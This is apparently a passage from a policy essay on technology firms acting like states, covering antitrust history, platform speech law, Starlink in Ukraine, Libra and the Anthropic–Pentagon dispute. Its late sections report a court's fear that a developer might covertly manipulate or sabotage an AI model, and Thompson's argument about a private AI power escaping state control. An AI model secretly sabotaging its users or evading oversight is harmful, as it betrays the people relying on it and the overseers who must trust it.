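The commitment restored Western Union's independence and let independent telephone companies connect to AT&T's long-distance network, but it did not preserve local competition. AT&T kept acquiring independents, often by swapping territory with them, and in 1921 Congress let regulators exempt telephone mergers from antitrust law. By the 1930s AT&T had about four-fifths of the country's telephones. (The Post Office had run the telephone and telegraph systems for a year from 1918 and raised their prices, which did little for the cause of public ownership.)

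The 1956 decree settled a lawsuit in which the government had wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T. Instead, AT&T had to license all of its nearly 8,000 existing patents, including those on the transistor, and American firms could use almost all of them for free. To measure the effect, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, by Watzinger, Fackler, Nagler and colleagues, compared how often other firms' new patents cited Bell's patents with how often they cited similar patents from elsewhere. An early version of the study found that citations of Bell's patents rose by about 17% over the first five years, mainly because of young and small companies.

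The increase came entirely from outside telecommunications. Western Electric still supplied nearly all of AT&T's equipment, so a firm that invented a better telephone exchange had almost nobody to sell it to. Citations are an imperfect measure of invention, but the difference between industries would be hard to explain if the decree had had no effect. It also suggests that access to technology does not create competitors while the incumbent controls the market they need to enter.

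The government sued again in 1974, and AT&T agreed in 1982 to a break-up that took effect in 1984. Seven regional companies took over the local networks. They could not sell long-distance service or make equipment, which is a clear case of structural separation. They also had to give every long-distance company equal connections.

AT&T's share of the long-distance market fell from about 90% in 1984 to a little over half by the mid-1990s. Long-distance prices fell sharply, but it is unclear how much competition contributed, because regulators were also cutting the fees that long-distance companies paid to local networks and shifting the cost to monthly bills. Watzinger and Schnitzer's *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* finds that American telecommunications patenting increased after the break-up.

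Congress removed the main restrictions on the regional companies in 1996, and they began to merge. One of them bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name. The old national monopoly did not return, because by then mobile and cable companies offered telephone service too.

### Rules about content

The measures against AT&T mostly did not address what people said over its lines. Governing the Associated Press was less simple because its product was speech.

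The modern Associated Press (AP), a non-profit cooperative formed in 1900, let many members block local competitors from joining. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court held that this broke antitrust law. The AP argued that it was shielded by the First Amendment's protection of free speech and a free press, but Justice Hugo Black replied that the Constitution does not guarantee "freedom to combine to keep others from publishing." When judging applications, the AP could no longer consider how a new member would affect competition with existing members, but the ruling did not control what news it reported.

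Le (2024), in *Network Competition and Exclusive Contracts*, simulates an earlier ban on the AP's exclusive territories. Newspapers that the AP shut out were natural customers for the United Press, which had entered as a rival agency in 1907. Under the simulated ban, the United Press would have had 30% fewer members in 1920 and 40% fewer in 1924, and would probably have closed. The result depends on a model of how newspapers choose their suppliers, though letters from the United Press's board confirm that the agency was barely breaking even. If Le is right, opening the AP to every newspaper could have left the country with only one network.

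Broadcasting got much stricter rules. Stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, so from 1927 a federal commission issued temporary licences to stations that served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) took over in 1934. From 1949 its fairness doctrine also required stations to cover controversial public issues and air opposing views.

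The FCC rarely took a licence away, but a station could lose one. WLBT, a television station in Mississippi, suppressed coverage of the civil rights movement. A church group challenged its licence in 1964, and in 1969 a federal court overturned the FCC's decision to renew the licence.

*Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969) began when a preacher attacked the journalist Fred Cook on a Pennsylvania radio station. Cook asked for free time to reply, and the station refused. The Supreme Court unanimously sided with Cook. It reasoned that because there were fewer frequencies than people who wanted to broadcast, a licence holder had no right to monopolise one, and the rights of viewers and listeners were "paramount". Five years later, the Court unanimously struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a similar right of reply in newspapers. Unlike broadcasters, newspapers did not need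 a government licence, even in towns that had only one.

Politicians could also use the fairness doctrine against stations they opposed. In a 1976 book, the former CBS News president Fred Friendly reported that Democrats had encouraged Cook's work and organised complaints to discourage right-wing stations. Critics added that a station could avoid trouble by broadcasting nothing controversial.

The FCC abolished the Fairness Doctrine in 1987, after President Reagan vetoed a bill that would have written it into law. Hazlett and Sosa (1997), in *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?*, found that the share of AM radio stations with news, talk and similar formats rose from about 7% in 1987 to 28% in 1995. This fits the critics' view that the rule had discouraged discussion. But music was also moving to FM, which gave AM stations another reason to switch to talk. The figures also don't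 show whether listeners heard more than one side of an issue.

### The company town

A shipbuilding company owned the town of Chickasaw, Alabama, including its streets, though it looked like any other town. In the 1940s Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, was convicted of trespassing there after she refused to stop handing out religious literature on a pavement near the post office. Although the First Amendment normally restrains only the government, the Supreme Court overturned her conviction by five votes to three in *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946). Justice Hugo Black, writing for the majority, reasoned that the more an owner opened property to the public for profit, the more the public's constitutional rights limited the owner's. He added that people in company towns needed uncensored information just as other citizens did.

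The Court extended this reasoning to a shopping centre in 1968 but reversed itself in 1976. Since then, a private body must follow the First Amendment under *Marsh* only if it does something that governments have traditionally and exclusively done. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Court held five to four that a private operator of New York's public-access television channels did not meet this test. The majority wrote that "merely hosting speech by others is not a traditional, exclusive public function".

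Courts have applied the same test to online platforms. Prager University, a conservative media group, sued YouTube for restricting some of its videos and argued that the platform had become a public forum. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in 2020, holding that YouTube hosts speech but does not run anything like a whole town.

The test makes *Marsh* very narrow. The Chickasaw company provided policing and sewers, but Marsh's need for the sidewalk had nothing to do with either. Black's point about citizens' need for information applies to a large platform at least as well as to a small Alabama town. On the other hand, residents of Chickasaw had to move to escape the company's rules, whereas a banned user can post elsewhere, though perhaps to a much smaller audience. Extending *Marsh* to platforms would also create a large practical problem. The First Amendment protects most insults,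 hoaxes and spam from government censorship, so a platform that had to obey it could remove very little.

### *Moody v. NetChoice*

In 2021 Florida and Texas tried to reach a similar result by statute. Florida prohibited large platforms from banning political candidates, and Texas prohibited them from removing posts because of the viewpoint they expressed. The Texas law described the platforms as common carriers. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, challenged both laws, and the appeals courts disagreed.

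In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), all nine justices sent the cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered, which might include direct messages and online marketplaces. Five justices also addressed the best-known services, writing that Facebook engages in expression when it selects and orders posts for its News Feed under its own content rules, much as a newspaper editor does. They added that a state may not override those choices to produce what it considers a better balance of views. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by two others, called this part of the opinion non-binding. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote separately that the common carrier argument deserved serious study.

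The majority did not rule on feeds that respond only to what users do and apply no content standards of the platform's own. Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted whether a company expresses anything when its algorithm simply shows people what they seem to like, or when it leaves an AI system to decide what counts as hateful.

In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025), a federal appeals court let California enforce most of a law restricting personalised feeds for children while the case continued. The court found that NetChoice had not shown that such feeds were generally expressive, and thought that whether a feed was expressive would depend on how it worked.

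The reasoning in *Moody* can also be used against platforms. A ten-year-old girl died after TikTok recommended a video of a "blackout challenge" to her, and her mother sued. Section 230, a federal law, protects websites from liability for what other people post. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), an appeals court reasoned that if recommendations are a platform's own speech, Section 230 does not cover them. Another appeals court rejected a similar claim against Facebook's owner in 2025, so companies cannot be sure whether they will lose their immunity by claiming editorial rights.

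*Moody* limits the common carrier approach most where a platform ranks and removes posts under its own standards. It leaves more room for rules about competition. In 1997 the Supreme Court let Congress require cable companies to carry local television stations, because the rule was meant to keep those stations in business and did not depend on their views. Services that deliver messages without selecting them, such as email and internet access, are also closer to the telephone. But in January 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the FCC's common carrier rules for internet providers, because it read the existing statute as putting those providers in a different category. Congress could change that statute, but it could not use an ordinary law to remove the protection that *Moody* recognised.

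## Which functions of a state do technology firms perform today?

Five justices in *Moody* compared Facebook to a newspaper editor, while the political scientist Ian Bremmer compares the largest technology firms to states. In a 2021 *Foreign Affairs* essay quoted by The Week, he wrote that they exercise "a form of sovereignty" over digital space. On the checklist of state powers, the firms come closest to a state in making rules and controlling wartime communications. Their best-known attempt at a currency failed, and they have no army or power to tax.

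### Bremmer's claim and his revision

Bremmer's summary of the essay, *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, relies heavily on what followed the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Facebook and Twitter suspended President Trump, and Amazon, Apple and Google removed Parler, a social network that rioters had used. Bremmer exaggerated when he wrote that Congress and the courts were powerless to respond, since the House of Representatives impeached Trump within a week and prosecutors eventually charged more than 1,500 people. But the companies acted faster, and no government ordered them to.

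Bremmer also argued that, unlike earlier giants such as the East India Company, which operated in physical space and through governments, technology firms built the digital space they govern and write its rules. He conceded that states create corporations, and that the servers, money and staff behind digital space are all on some state's territory.

In 2021, Bremmer imagined futures in which either companies or states came out on top. By 2025, in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, he described a hybrid instead. In China, technology firms serve the Communist Party. In the United States, he sees a "fusion" of company and state power, in which the people who control satellites and AI systems also shape public policy. His main example is Elon Musk, who spent nearly $300 million helping Trump win the 2024 election and then received wide authority over federal agencies while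 keeping his companies.

That example quickly became outdated, because Musk left the government at the end of May 2025. He and Trump were soon feuding, and Trump threatened to cancel the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Like Bodin's dukes, Musk had been given his public powers by someone who could take them back. The fusion may still be real in a weaker sense, because the government and the firms still needed each other after he left.

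### Rules and appeals

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sets rules on what more than three billion people may post, detects violations and imposes penalties. In 2020 it added something like a court, the Oversight Board, whose members are outside lawyers, journalists and academics. Meta pays them through a trust that it set up with $130 million. The Board's decision on a particular post binds Meta unless carrying it out would break the law, but its advice on general policy is not binding.

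Much of what courts do is hold authorities to their published rules, and the Board did this to Facebook in its best-known case, on Trump's suspension. In May 2021 it agreed that Facebook had been right to suspend him, but objected to making the suspension indefinite, a penalty that did not exist in Facebook's rules. It gave Facebook six months to choose a proper penalty, and Facebook chose a two-year suspension.

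The Board decides very few cases, though. Users sent it more than a million appeals in 2021, and it decided 20. It also has little control over Meta's rules. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful speech, and the Board later criticised the company for acting hastily. Many constitutional courts could have struck down such a change, but the Board could only make recommendations.

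Courts can also overrule Meta. In July 2021 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Facebook's terms for removing hate speech were invalid, because the company had not promised to tell users about a removal or to hear their side before suspending an account. The European Union's Digital Services Act now requires platforms to give reasons for removing posts and lets users take disputes to certified outside bodies, whose decisions are not binding. European users can therefore learn the reasons for some of Meta's decisions and sometimes get them overruled. But neither they nor Meta's other shareholders can remove Mark Zuckerberg, who controls a majority of the shareholder votes.

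### Communications in war

SpaceX sent Starlink satellite terminals to Ukraine within days of the Russian invasion in February 2022. Musk said that Starlink had never covered Crimea and that he had refused a request to extend it there, disputing a 2023 report by his biographer Walter Isaacson that he had switched off coverage near Crimea to stop a Ukrainian drone attack on Russian ships. Isaacson conceded that his account was flawed, but the legal scholar Anu Bradford (2026) repeats it in *Comment la technologie redessine l'ordre mondial*.

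The evidence for a shutdown is better elsewhere. *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025), a Reuters investigation reprinted in The Asian Age, cites three people familiar with Musk's order. They said that in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, he told an engineer to cut Starlink coverage in areas including Kherson, and that staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces said troops then failed to surround a Russian position at Beryslav, though Ukraine later retook the town. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but identified no errors. The three people who described the order are anonymous, but soldiers and officials separately described a blackout at about the same time.

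In February 2026, at the Ukrainian defence minister's request, SpaceX switched off every Starlink terminal in Ukraine that was not on a list approved by his ministry, to stop Russian troops from using the network. In BBC News' *Musk cuts Starlink access for Russian forces* (2026), one Ukrainian drone operator estimates that the Russians lost half their offensive capacity, while other soldiers noticed little difference. The effect may have been brief, since OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, reports that by 9 February an adviser to the ministry was describing mass deliveries of replacement Russian terminals.

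New restrictions hurt Ukraine that October. Schneid (2026), in *Ukraine's Satellite Disruption Exposes a Central Risk of Modern Warfare*, describes them as abrupt and says they covered both Starlink and Starshield, SpaceX's network for governments. According to Averre (2026), in *How Ukraine is using SpaceX to escape Elon Musk*, they disrupted battlefield communications for much of the month and made some of Ukraine's most effective interceptor drones practically useless.

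Averre points out that a military depends on a satellite network differently than on an arms maker. An arms maker may withhold spare parts, but a tank it has already delivered still runs for a while, whereas a satellite operator provides a continuous service that it can end at once. This is a severe form of infrastructural dependence, and it gives SpaceX something close to real state power on this item of the checklist, at least along the front line.

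This power has limits, because customers who feel threatened look for substitutes. On 27 October a Ukrainian and a Danish company announced that they had successfully tested a satellite launched by SpaceX, the first for a separate Ukrainian network. *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own* (Tucker and Lawrence, 2026) reports that other militaries are also looking for alternatives. *The US space industry will suffer for Ukraine's Starlink outage, experts say* (Tucker, 2026) quotes one complaint: "We naturally insist that it works if we're paying for it." But a few satellites cannot soon replace Starlink's network of thousands.

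### Money

In June 2019 Facebook announced Libra, a digital currency that people could send by phone. A Geneva-based association of companies would issue it and hold a reserve of bank deposits and short-term government bonds in several currencies to keep its value fairly steady. Facebook's services already had more than two billion users. Governments feared that people in countries with weak currencies would switch to Libra, leaving those countries' central banks with less influence over prices and interest rates.

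That September, the French and German finance ministers declared that no private body could claim monetary power, which belonged to sovereign nations. In October two American senators warned Visa, Mastercard and the payment firm Stripe that joining Libra could bring closer scrutiny of their whole business. All three and eBay withdrew within days. PayPal had left shortly before the warning. The association then replaced its plan for a single new currency with tokens each tied mainly to one existing currency, and renamed the project Diem. It still could not get American regulators' approval, and in January 2022 it sold its technology to a small California bank for about $200 million.

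Governments could stop Libra without passing a law to ban it, because a currency needs banks to hold its reserves and payment firms to connect it to shops, and these businesses operate under licences. An American law of July 2025 allows approved companies to issue tokens worth a dollar each, but a listed company whose main business is not finance needs the unanimous consent of a committee of senior officials. Even if Libra had worked as first planned, its value would have come from the state currencies in its reserve.

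### Diplomacy

Denmark appointed Casper Klynge as its first technology ambassador in 2017. He worked from Silicon Valley and treated the companies there much as other ambassadors treat governments. He left in 2020 to run Microsoft's relations with European governments. AI executives also attended the June 2026 summit of the G7, a group of seven large democracies.

These contacts show that governments want something from the firms, but they do not make the firms equal to states. Governments can grant each other's ambassadors legal immunity and sign agreements that bind them under international law, and a company can do neither. The closest firms have come to signing a treaty is probably the Christchurch Call of 2019, a set of promises to remove terrorist material from the internet. Facebook, Google and others joined it alongside governments after a gunman broadcast a massacre in New Zealand.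 The Call is voluntary for governments and companies alike, but it goes beyond lobbying because the companies made commitments in their own names and the governments needed them to.

### Public administration

Government offices increasingly rely on computers rented from cloud companies. The research firm Synergy estimated Amazon's share of the world cloud market at about 29% in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft's at 20% and Google's at 13%. On 20 October that year, a fault at Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted banks, messaging apps and the website of Britain's tax authority. Customers can switch provider, but Britain's competition regulator found in 2025 that fewer than 1% did so each year.

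This is dependence on a supplier, which differs from handing over a function of government. The Roman tax companies decided how much to extract from a province. A cloud provider does not decide who owes tax or who gets a pension, but it can stop the officials who decide these things from working. The political scientist Stephen Weymouth writes that governments are now trying to contain this "infrastructural power". Bosoer notes that the United States is among the few not demanding more digital sovereignty, arguably because most of the companies are American.

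### Knowledge of security weaknesses

States have long employed specialists to look for flaws in cryptography, the mathematics that protects payments, messages and official secrets. A government that finds a flaw first can read other people's communications and protect its own. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) is mainly responsible for this work.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic 2026). The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the official "post-quantum" standards,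 which rely on different mathematics, did not share the weaknesses.

Three days earlier, eight firms including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft had backed the government's advice to move to those standards as soon as possible, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Some of them had information they could not share, so the public had to take the warning on trust. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quotes the head of Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from attack, as saying, "Yes, we were briefed on something."

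The government took part in deciding what the companies did with this knowledge. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked the laboratories to pause the research, partly because it feared China might steal it, and that it was unclear whether all of them did. Unnamed sources in a Reuters report, published by The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused at the NSA's request. The agency was also considering security clearances for people who do such work and a right to see any important finding first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that who sees what, and when, was a decision for the government.

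An earlier precedent dates from the 1970s, when designers at IBM discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking codes. They kept it secret at the NSA's request until outside researchers published it around 1990. The NSA already knew the technique when IBM discovered it, but the companies' progress in 2026 seems to have surprised the agency. This suggests that some of the most sensitive knowledge a state can have now appears first in private laboratories.

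### What is missing

No technology firm has an army or the power to tax, and the firms' security guards work under state law. Apple takes a commission of up to 30% on many digital sales in its App Store, and developers who want to reach iPhone owners have few ways to avoid it. But they owe it only when they sell something, whereas a state can tax people merely for living in its territory.

The closest a technology firm comes to governing territory is at Starbase, in southern Texas, where SpaceX builds and launches rockets. In May 2025 its residents, most of whom had ties to the company, voted to make it a city and elected a SpaceX executive as mayor. Like other Texas cities, Starbase can pass local rules within limits set by the state. Its residents are subject to state and federal courts, so the city resembles the company town of Chickasaw much more than Bombay under the East India Company.

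Technology firms need a state's law to exist as companies. They can choose which state's law applies, as SpaceX did when it moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024.

### Sovereigns, assets or a shift to private hands

Bremmer's original reading, that firms are new sovereigns, fits the Kherson shutdown best. If the Reuters account is right, Musk changed the course of a battle, and the Pentagon could offer Ukrainian officials little explanation. In an extract from his 2025 essay in The Living Library, Bremmer extends the firms' sovereignty from digital space into the physical world, and satellites are the clearest case. But sovereignty means final authority, and Musk said he would have turned on coverage in Crimea if the American president had ordered it. Libra is stronger evidence against this reading, because governments stopped the project before it issued any coins.

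Bradford (2026) calls technology firms "central assets for governments" that want economic growth and security. She thinks states remain stronger because they can coerce companies, and she repeats the political scientist Stephen Walt's question about which will still exist in a hundred years, Facebook or France. Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021) summarises Walt's case, which includes the steady growth in the number of independent states since 1945. But survival is a poor test of present power, since the East India Company ruled Bengal for decades and no longer exists. Bradford's more useful point is that governments often could control these firms but choose not to, for fear of weakening companies they need.

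The cryptography episode supports Bradford's description, since the firms told their home government first and reportedly stopped work when it asked. A commentary from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, adds that OpenAI accepted a government-supervised release of its GPT-5.6 model and that governments increasingly treat such models as strategic assets. In 2025 the US Army also commissioned senior executives from Meta, OpenAI and the software firm Palantir as reserve officers. Bradford's description fits less well when a firm can threaten its own government. During his quarrel with Trump, Musk said he would retire the spacecraft that carries American astronauts. He soon withdrew the threat, but NASA lawyers had already begun to study whether his statement counted as notice to end the contract.

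For most countries, these firms are another country's assets. Ukraine and Denmark cannot commission the firms' executives as military officers or cancel large contracts with them, so an American company can look much more like a sovereign to their governments than to the US government.

The legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, thinks the rivalry between countries may matter less than a shift of authority from public to private hands. Machine learning began in publicly funded universities, but by 2022 industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. He also argues that users have the most interest in restraining the firms but the least leverage over them. His comparison with the East India Company is weaker, because it relies on the claim that the company controlled half of world trade.

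Rocket launches, cloud computing and code-breaking support Chesterman's argument, since governments once did much more of this work themselves. The war in Ukraine supports it too. According to *Silicon Valley and War* (2026), technology firms have become decisive actors there and present themselves as providers of security. Other examples fit the argument poorly. Governments never ran social networks, so Meta did not take over its rule-making from them. In the United States, private companies have owned the main communication networks since the 1840s.

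Chesterman's evidence is also stronger for the loss of ability than for the loss of authority. The NSA did not make the discoveries that the companies reported, but it still got a say in who could learn of them. It is unclear how much control the agency has. Reuters could not establish whether its proposed restrictions would be legally binding or who would enforce them, and the US government's last major attempt to control cryptography, in the 1990s, failed.

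## Who gives way when a technology firm and a government clash?

An open clash gives outsiders a rare chance to see which side can make the other do something. The clash over Libra was one-sided, since governments stopped the project before it issued a coin. Six other clashes had more varied results.

| Clash | What the state wanted | What each side threatened or did | Who gave way | How long it took |
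|---|---|---|---|---|
| China and Ant Group, from 2020 | Bank-style rules for Ant's lending | China halted Ant's share sale; Ant made no threat | Ant | 10 days to halt the sale, over two years to finish the overhaul |
| Australia and Facebook, 2021 | Payments to news publishers | Australia planned compulsory arbitration; Facebook blocked news | Both, partly | About a week |
| Canada and Meta, from 2023 | Payments to news publishers | Canada passed a similar law; Meta blocked news | Not Meta | The block lasted more than two years |
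| Brazil and X, 2024 | Removal of accounts, and a legal representative | Brazil fined and blocked X; X closed its office | X | 39 days from the start of the block |
| United States and TikTok, 2024–26 | A sale by its Chinese owner, ByteDance | Congress legislated for a ban; TikTok sued | ByteDance, mostly | 21 months |
| United States and Anthropic, 2026 | Military use of its AI for anything lawful | The government threatened exclusion or compulsion; Anthropic refused and later sued | Neither so far | More than nine months |

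### Ant, Facebook, X and TikTok

Ant Group, the payments and lending company that Jack Ma founded, planned to raise about $34 billion on 5 November 2020 in what would have been the largest share sale in history. On 24 October, Ma gave a speech accusing regulators of stifling innovation. They summoned him on 2 November, and the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the sale the next day. The regulators had reason for concern, because Ant arranged an enormous number of consumer loans but funded only about 2% of the lending itself, which left banks with most of the risk. But they had known this for years, so the speech probably affected the timing. Ant agreed to restructure under the central bank's supervision. Ma gave up control of the company in January 2023, and regulators fined it about $1 billion that July.

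Australia's dispute with Facebook was much more even. In February 2021 Parliament was about to pass a law that would make large platforms bargain with news publishers and let an arbitrator set the price if they could not agree. Facebook removed all news from its Australian service, along with the pages of some health departments and emergency services. Within days the government offered amendments that would require the treasurer to consider a platform's existing deals with publishers before applying the law to it. Facebook restored news and signed several deals, and the government never applied the law to it. In 2024 Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced that it would not renew the deals. Publishers therefore got about three years of payments, and Meta avoided a legal duty to pay.

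Canada passed a similar law in June 2023, but it covered any dominant platform that carried news, so Meta could escape it by carrying none. Meta began blocking news that August and kept the block in place through a severe wildfire season, despite the prime minister's complaints. Google instead agreed to pay publishers C$100 million a year, probably because news was worth more to Google than to Meta. People expect a search engine to find news, whereas Meta said news made up less than 3% of what Facebook users saw in their feeds.

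X, Elon Musk's social network, gave way to Brazil's Supreme Court in 2024. Alexandre de Moraes, a judge on the court, had ordered X to block accounts that he said were spreading disinformation and attacking democracy. X refused. In August it closed its Brazilian office but tried to keep its Brazilian users, saying that Moraes had threatened to arrest its representative there. Moraes then ordered internet providers to block X throughout the country and froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, Musk's satellite internet service. X complied with the order to block accounts, appointed a representative and paid about $5 million in fines. Brazilians regained access on 8 October.

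TikTok had about 170 million American users when Congress voted in April 2024 to ban it unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it by 19 January 2025. Supporters of the law feared that the Chinese government could use the app to collect data or influence what Americans saw. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before the deadline, and TikTok shut down for less than a day. President Trump then declined to enforce the ban and extended the deadline several times. In January 2026 a new company with mostly non-Chinese investors took over the American app's data and content moderation. ByteDance kept just under 20% of the new company, licensed its recommendation algorithm to it and kept the advertising and shopping businesses. ByteDance gave up control of much of the service, but only after the president had left a valid law unenforced for a year. China's approval also mattered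 because its export rules covered the algorithm.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In the best-documented of these clashes, the American AI company Anthropic refused a demand from its own country's military. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its AI model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

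Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought Claude was not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human. He objected to surveillance because of the state of the law. Agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble these records into a picture of any person's life, so a promise to obey the law would not prevent such surveillance.

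Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence, met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February and pointed out that the threats were contradictory, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger and the second that Claude was essential.

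About an hour before the deadline on 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month transition for those that relied on them. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. If enforced, the ban would have covered Amazon, Microsoft and Google, whose data centres Anthropic needs. The same evening, OpenAI said it had agreed to supply its models for classified work.

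Hegseth made the designation formal in early March, under two laws. The legal publication Lawfare found only one earlier use of such powers that had been publicly reported. Anthropic challenged the designation under each law in a different court, and the two courts disagreed.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The department had written in its own memorandum that the risk grew as the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. It had first argued that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation, but undisputed evidence showed that the company could not reach or alter a model once the military had installed it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might sabotage a future version. Lin was unconvinced, partly because the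 department had kept negotiating. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, one of his under secretaries emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

The federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government on 25 September in the challenge to the other designation (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, D.C. Circuit, 2026). The majority said that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026) and rejected the claim of retaliation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had spoken of "spectacular overreach" (Notice & Comment, *D.C. Circuit Review*).

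The majority's fear has some basis, since a customer cannot fully inspect how a developer trained a model, so tests might miss a deliberate weakness. But the government conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other opaque AI model, which left only its distrust of Anthropic as grounds for the label. If a supplier's disagreement with the military is enough to justify that distrust, the same label could apply to many American companies. Anthropic makes a similar point in its request for a rehearing, which Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises as arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points even though Congress had described the threats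 it had in mind.

For now, the department can remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of contractors' work for the military. Lin's ruling blocks the wider ban across all federal agencies and the order to military contractors to cut every tie with Anthropic. The company asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

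So far each side has denied the other what it most wanted. The government has not obtained Claude without restrictions, and Anthropic has lost its place in military systems. The company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. The government's lawyers replied that Anthropic's valuation had risen during the dispute, which Lin attributed to her order suspending the measures. Parts of the government kept seeking Anthropic's technology. In April, news outlets reported that the NSA, part of the Department of Defense, had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

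### Can a state accept a private veto?

*Anthropic and Alignment*, which the technology analyst Ben Thompson published in Stratechery just after the ultimatum expired, argues that Anthropic misunderstood its position. Thompson thinks international law matters only when someone has the power to enforce it. Nuclear weapons change who has that power, which he illustrates by pointing out that the United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea. Amodei had himself compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and Thompson asks readers to take the comparison literally. He argues that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and then tried to dictate terms to the military, the government would have every reason to destroy it.

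Thompson does not think today's models rival the American military, but says Amodei, more than anyone, has argued that they are heading that way. If they are, Thompson sees two possible outcomes. Either Anthropic lets Congress and the president make the final decision about how its models are used, or the government destroys the company or removes Amodei. He argues that a state cannot tolerate an "independent power structure" that seeks freedom from its control. Thompson does not want Anthropic destroyed, and he considers Hegseth's attempted boycott extreme and inconsistent with the law. He also shares Amodei's unease about surveillance, but wants elected politicians to address it through new laws.

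Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, replied to this argument and to two other charges against Anthropic and its supporters. One was hypocrisy. The investor Marc Andreessen had mocked people who once wanted government control of AI and now opposed it. Wiblin answered that it matters how a government uses its control. Someone can want a fire chief to have the power to close streets and still object when the chief demands bribes to let people through. This seems right, and it refutes the charge against anyone who had not argued that the government should have unlimited power over AI.

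Wiblin answers Thompson's charge of naivety by arguing that a government's reaction can be predictable without being acceptable. He also doubts that fear of a private nuclear power explains what this government did. A government with that fear would presumably regulate the whole industry and ask Congress for new powers. This government instead punished one company over a contract and, according to Wiblin, accepted termination conditions from OpenAI that it had called intolerable from Anthropic.

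Wiblin's objection explains Hegseth's motives well, but it does less to weaken Thompson's prediction about what states will do once AI becomes decisive. Later events are a better test of that prediction, though only a partial one. Nine months later, Anthropic has neither submitted nor collapsed. Courts limited the penalties, and the military turned to other suppliers. Thompson could reply that AI is not yet powerful enough for his two outcomes to apply. That would be consistent with his essay, but it makes his argument hard to test for now.

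The third charge is that Anthropic's position is undemocratic. The charge's best-known advocate is Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril, who asked whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. Even a simple-sounding contract term can raise a policy question, since a ban on attacking innocent civilians, for instance, requires somebody to decide who counts as a civilian. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a supplier's ability to withhold or alter critical technology creates a wartime risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage.

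Wiblin concedes this may be a good reason to choose another supplier. But he thinks Luckey confuses a government's right to make its own decisions with a right to make private citizens carry them out. A country where people must work on projects they oppose or face ruin is less democratic. He also cites a poll in which nearly twice as many Americans supported AI companies restricting military use of their tools as said the military should use them however it liked. The poll is a weaker argument, because even if it shows that people want limits, Congress could set them, and voters can remove members of Congress.

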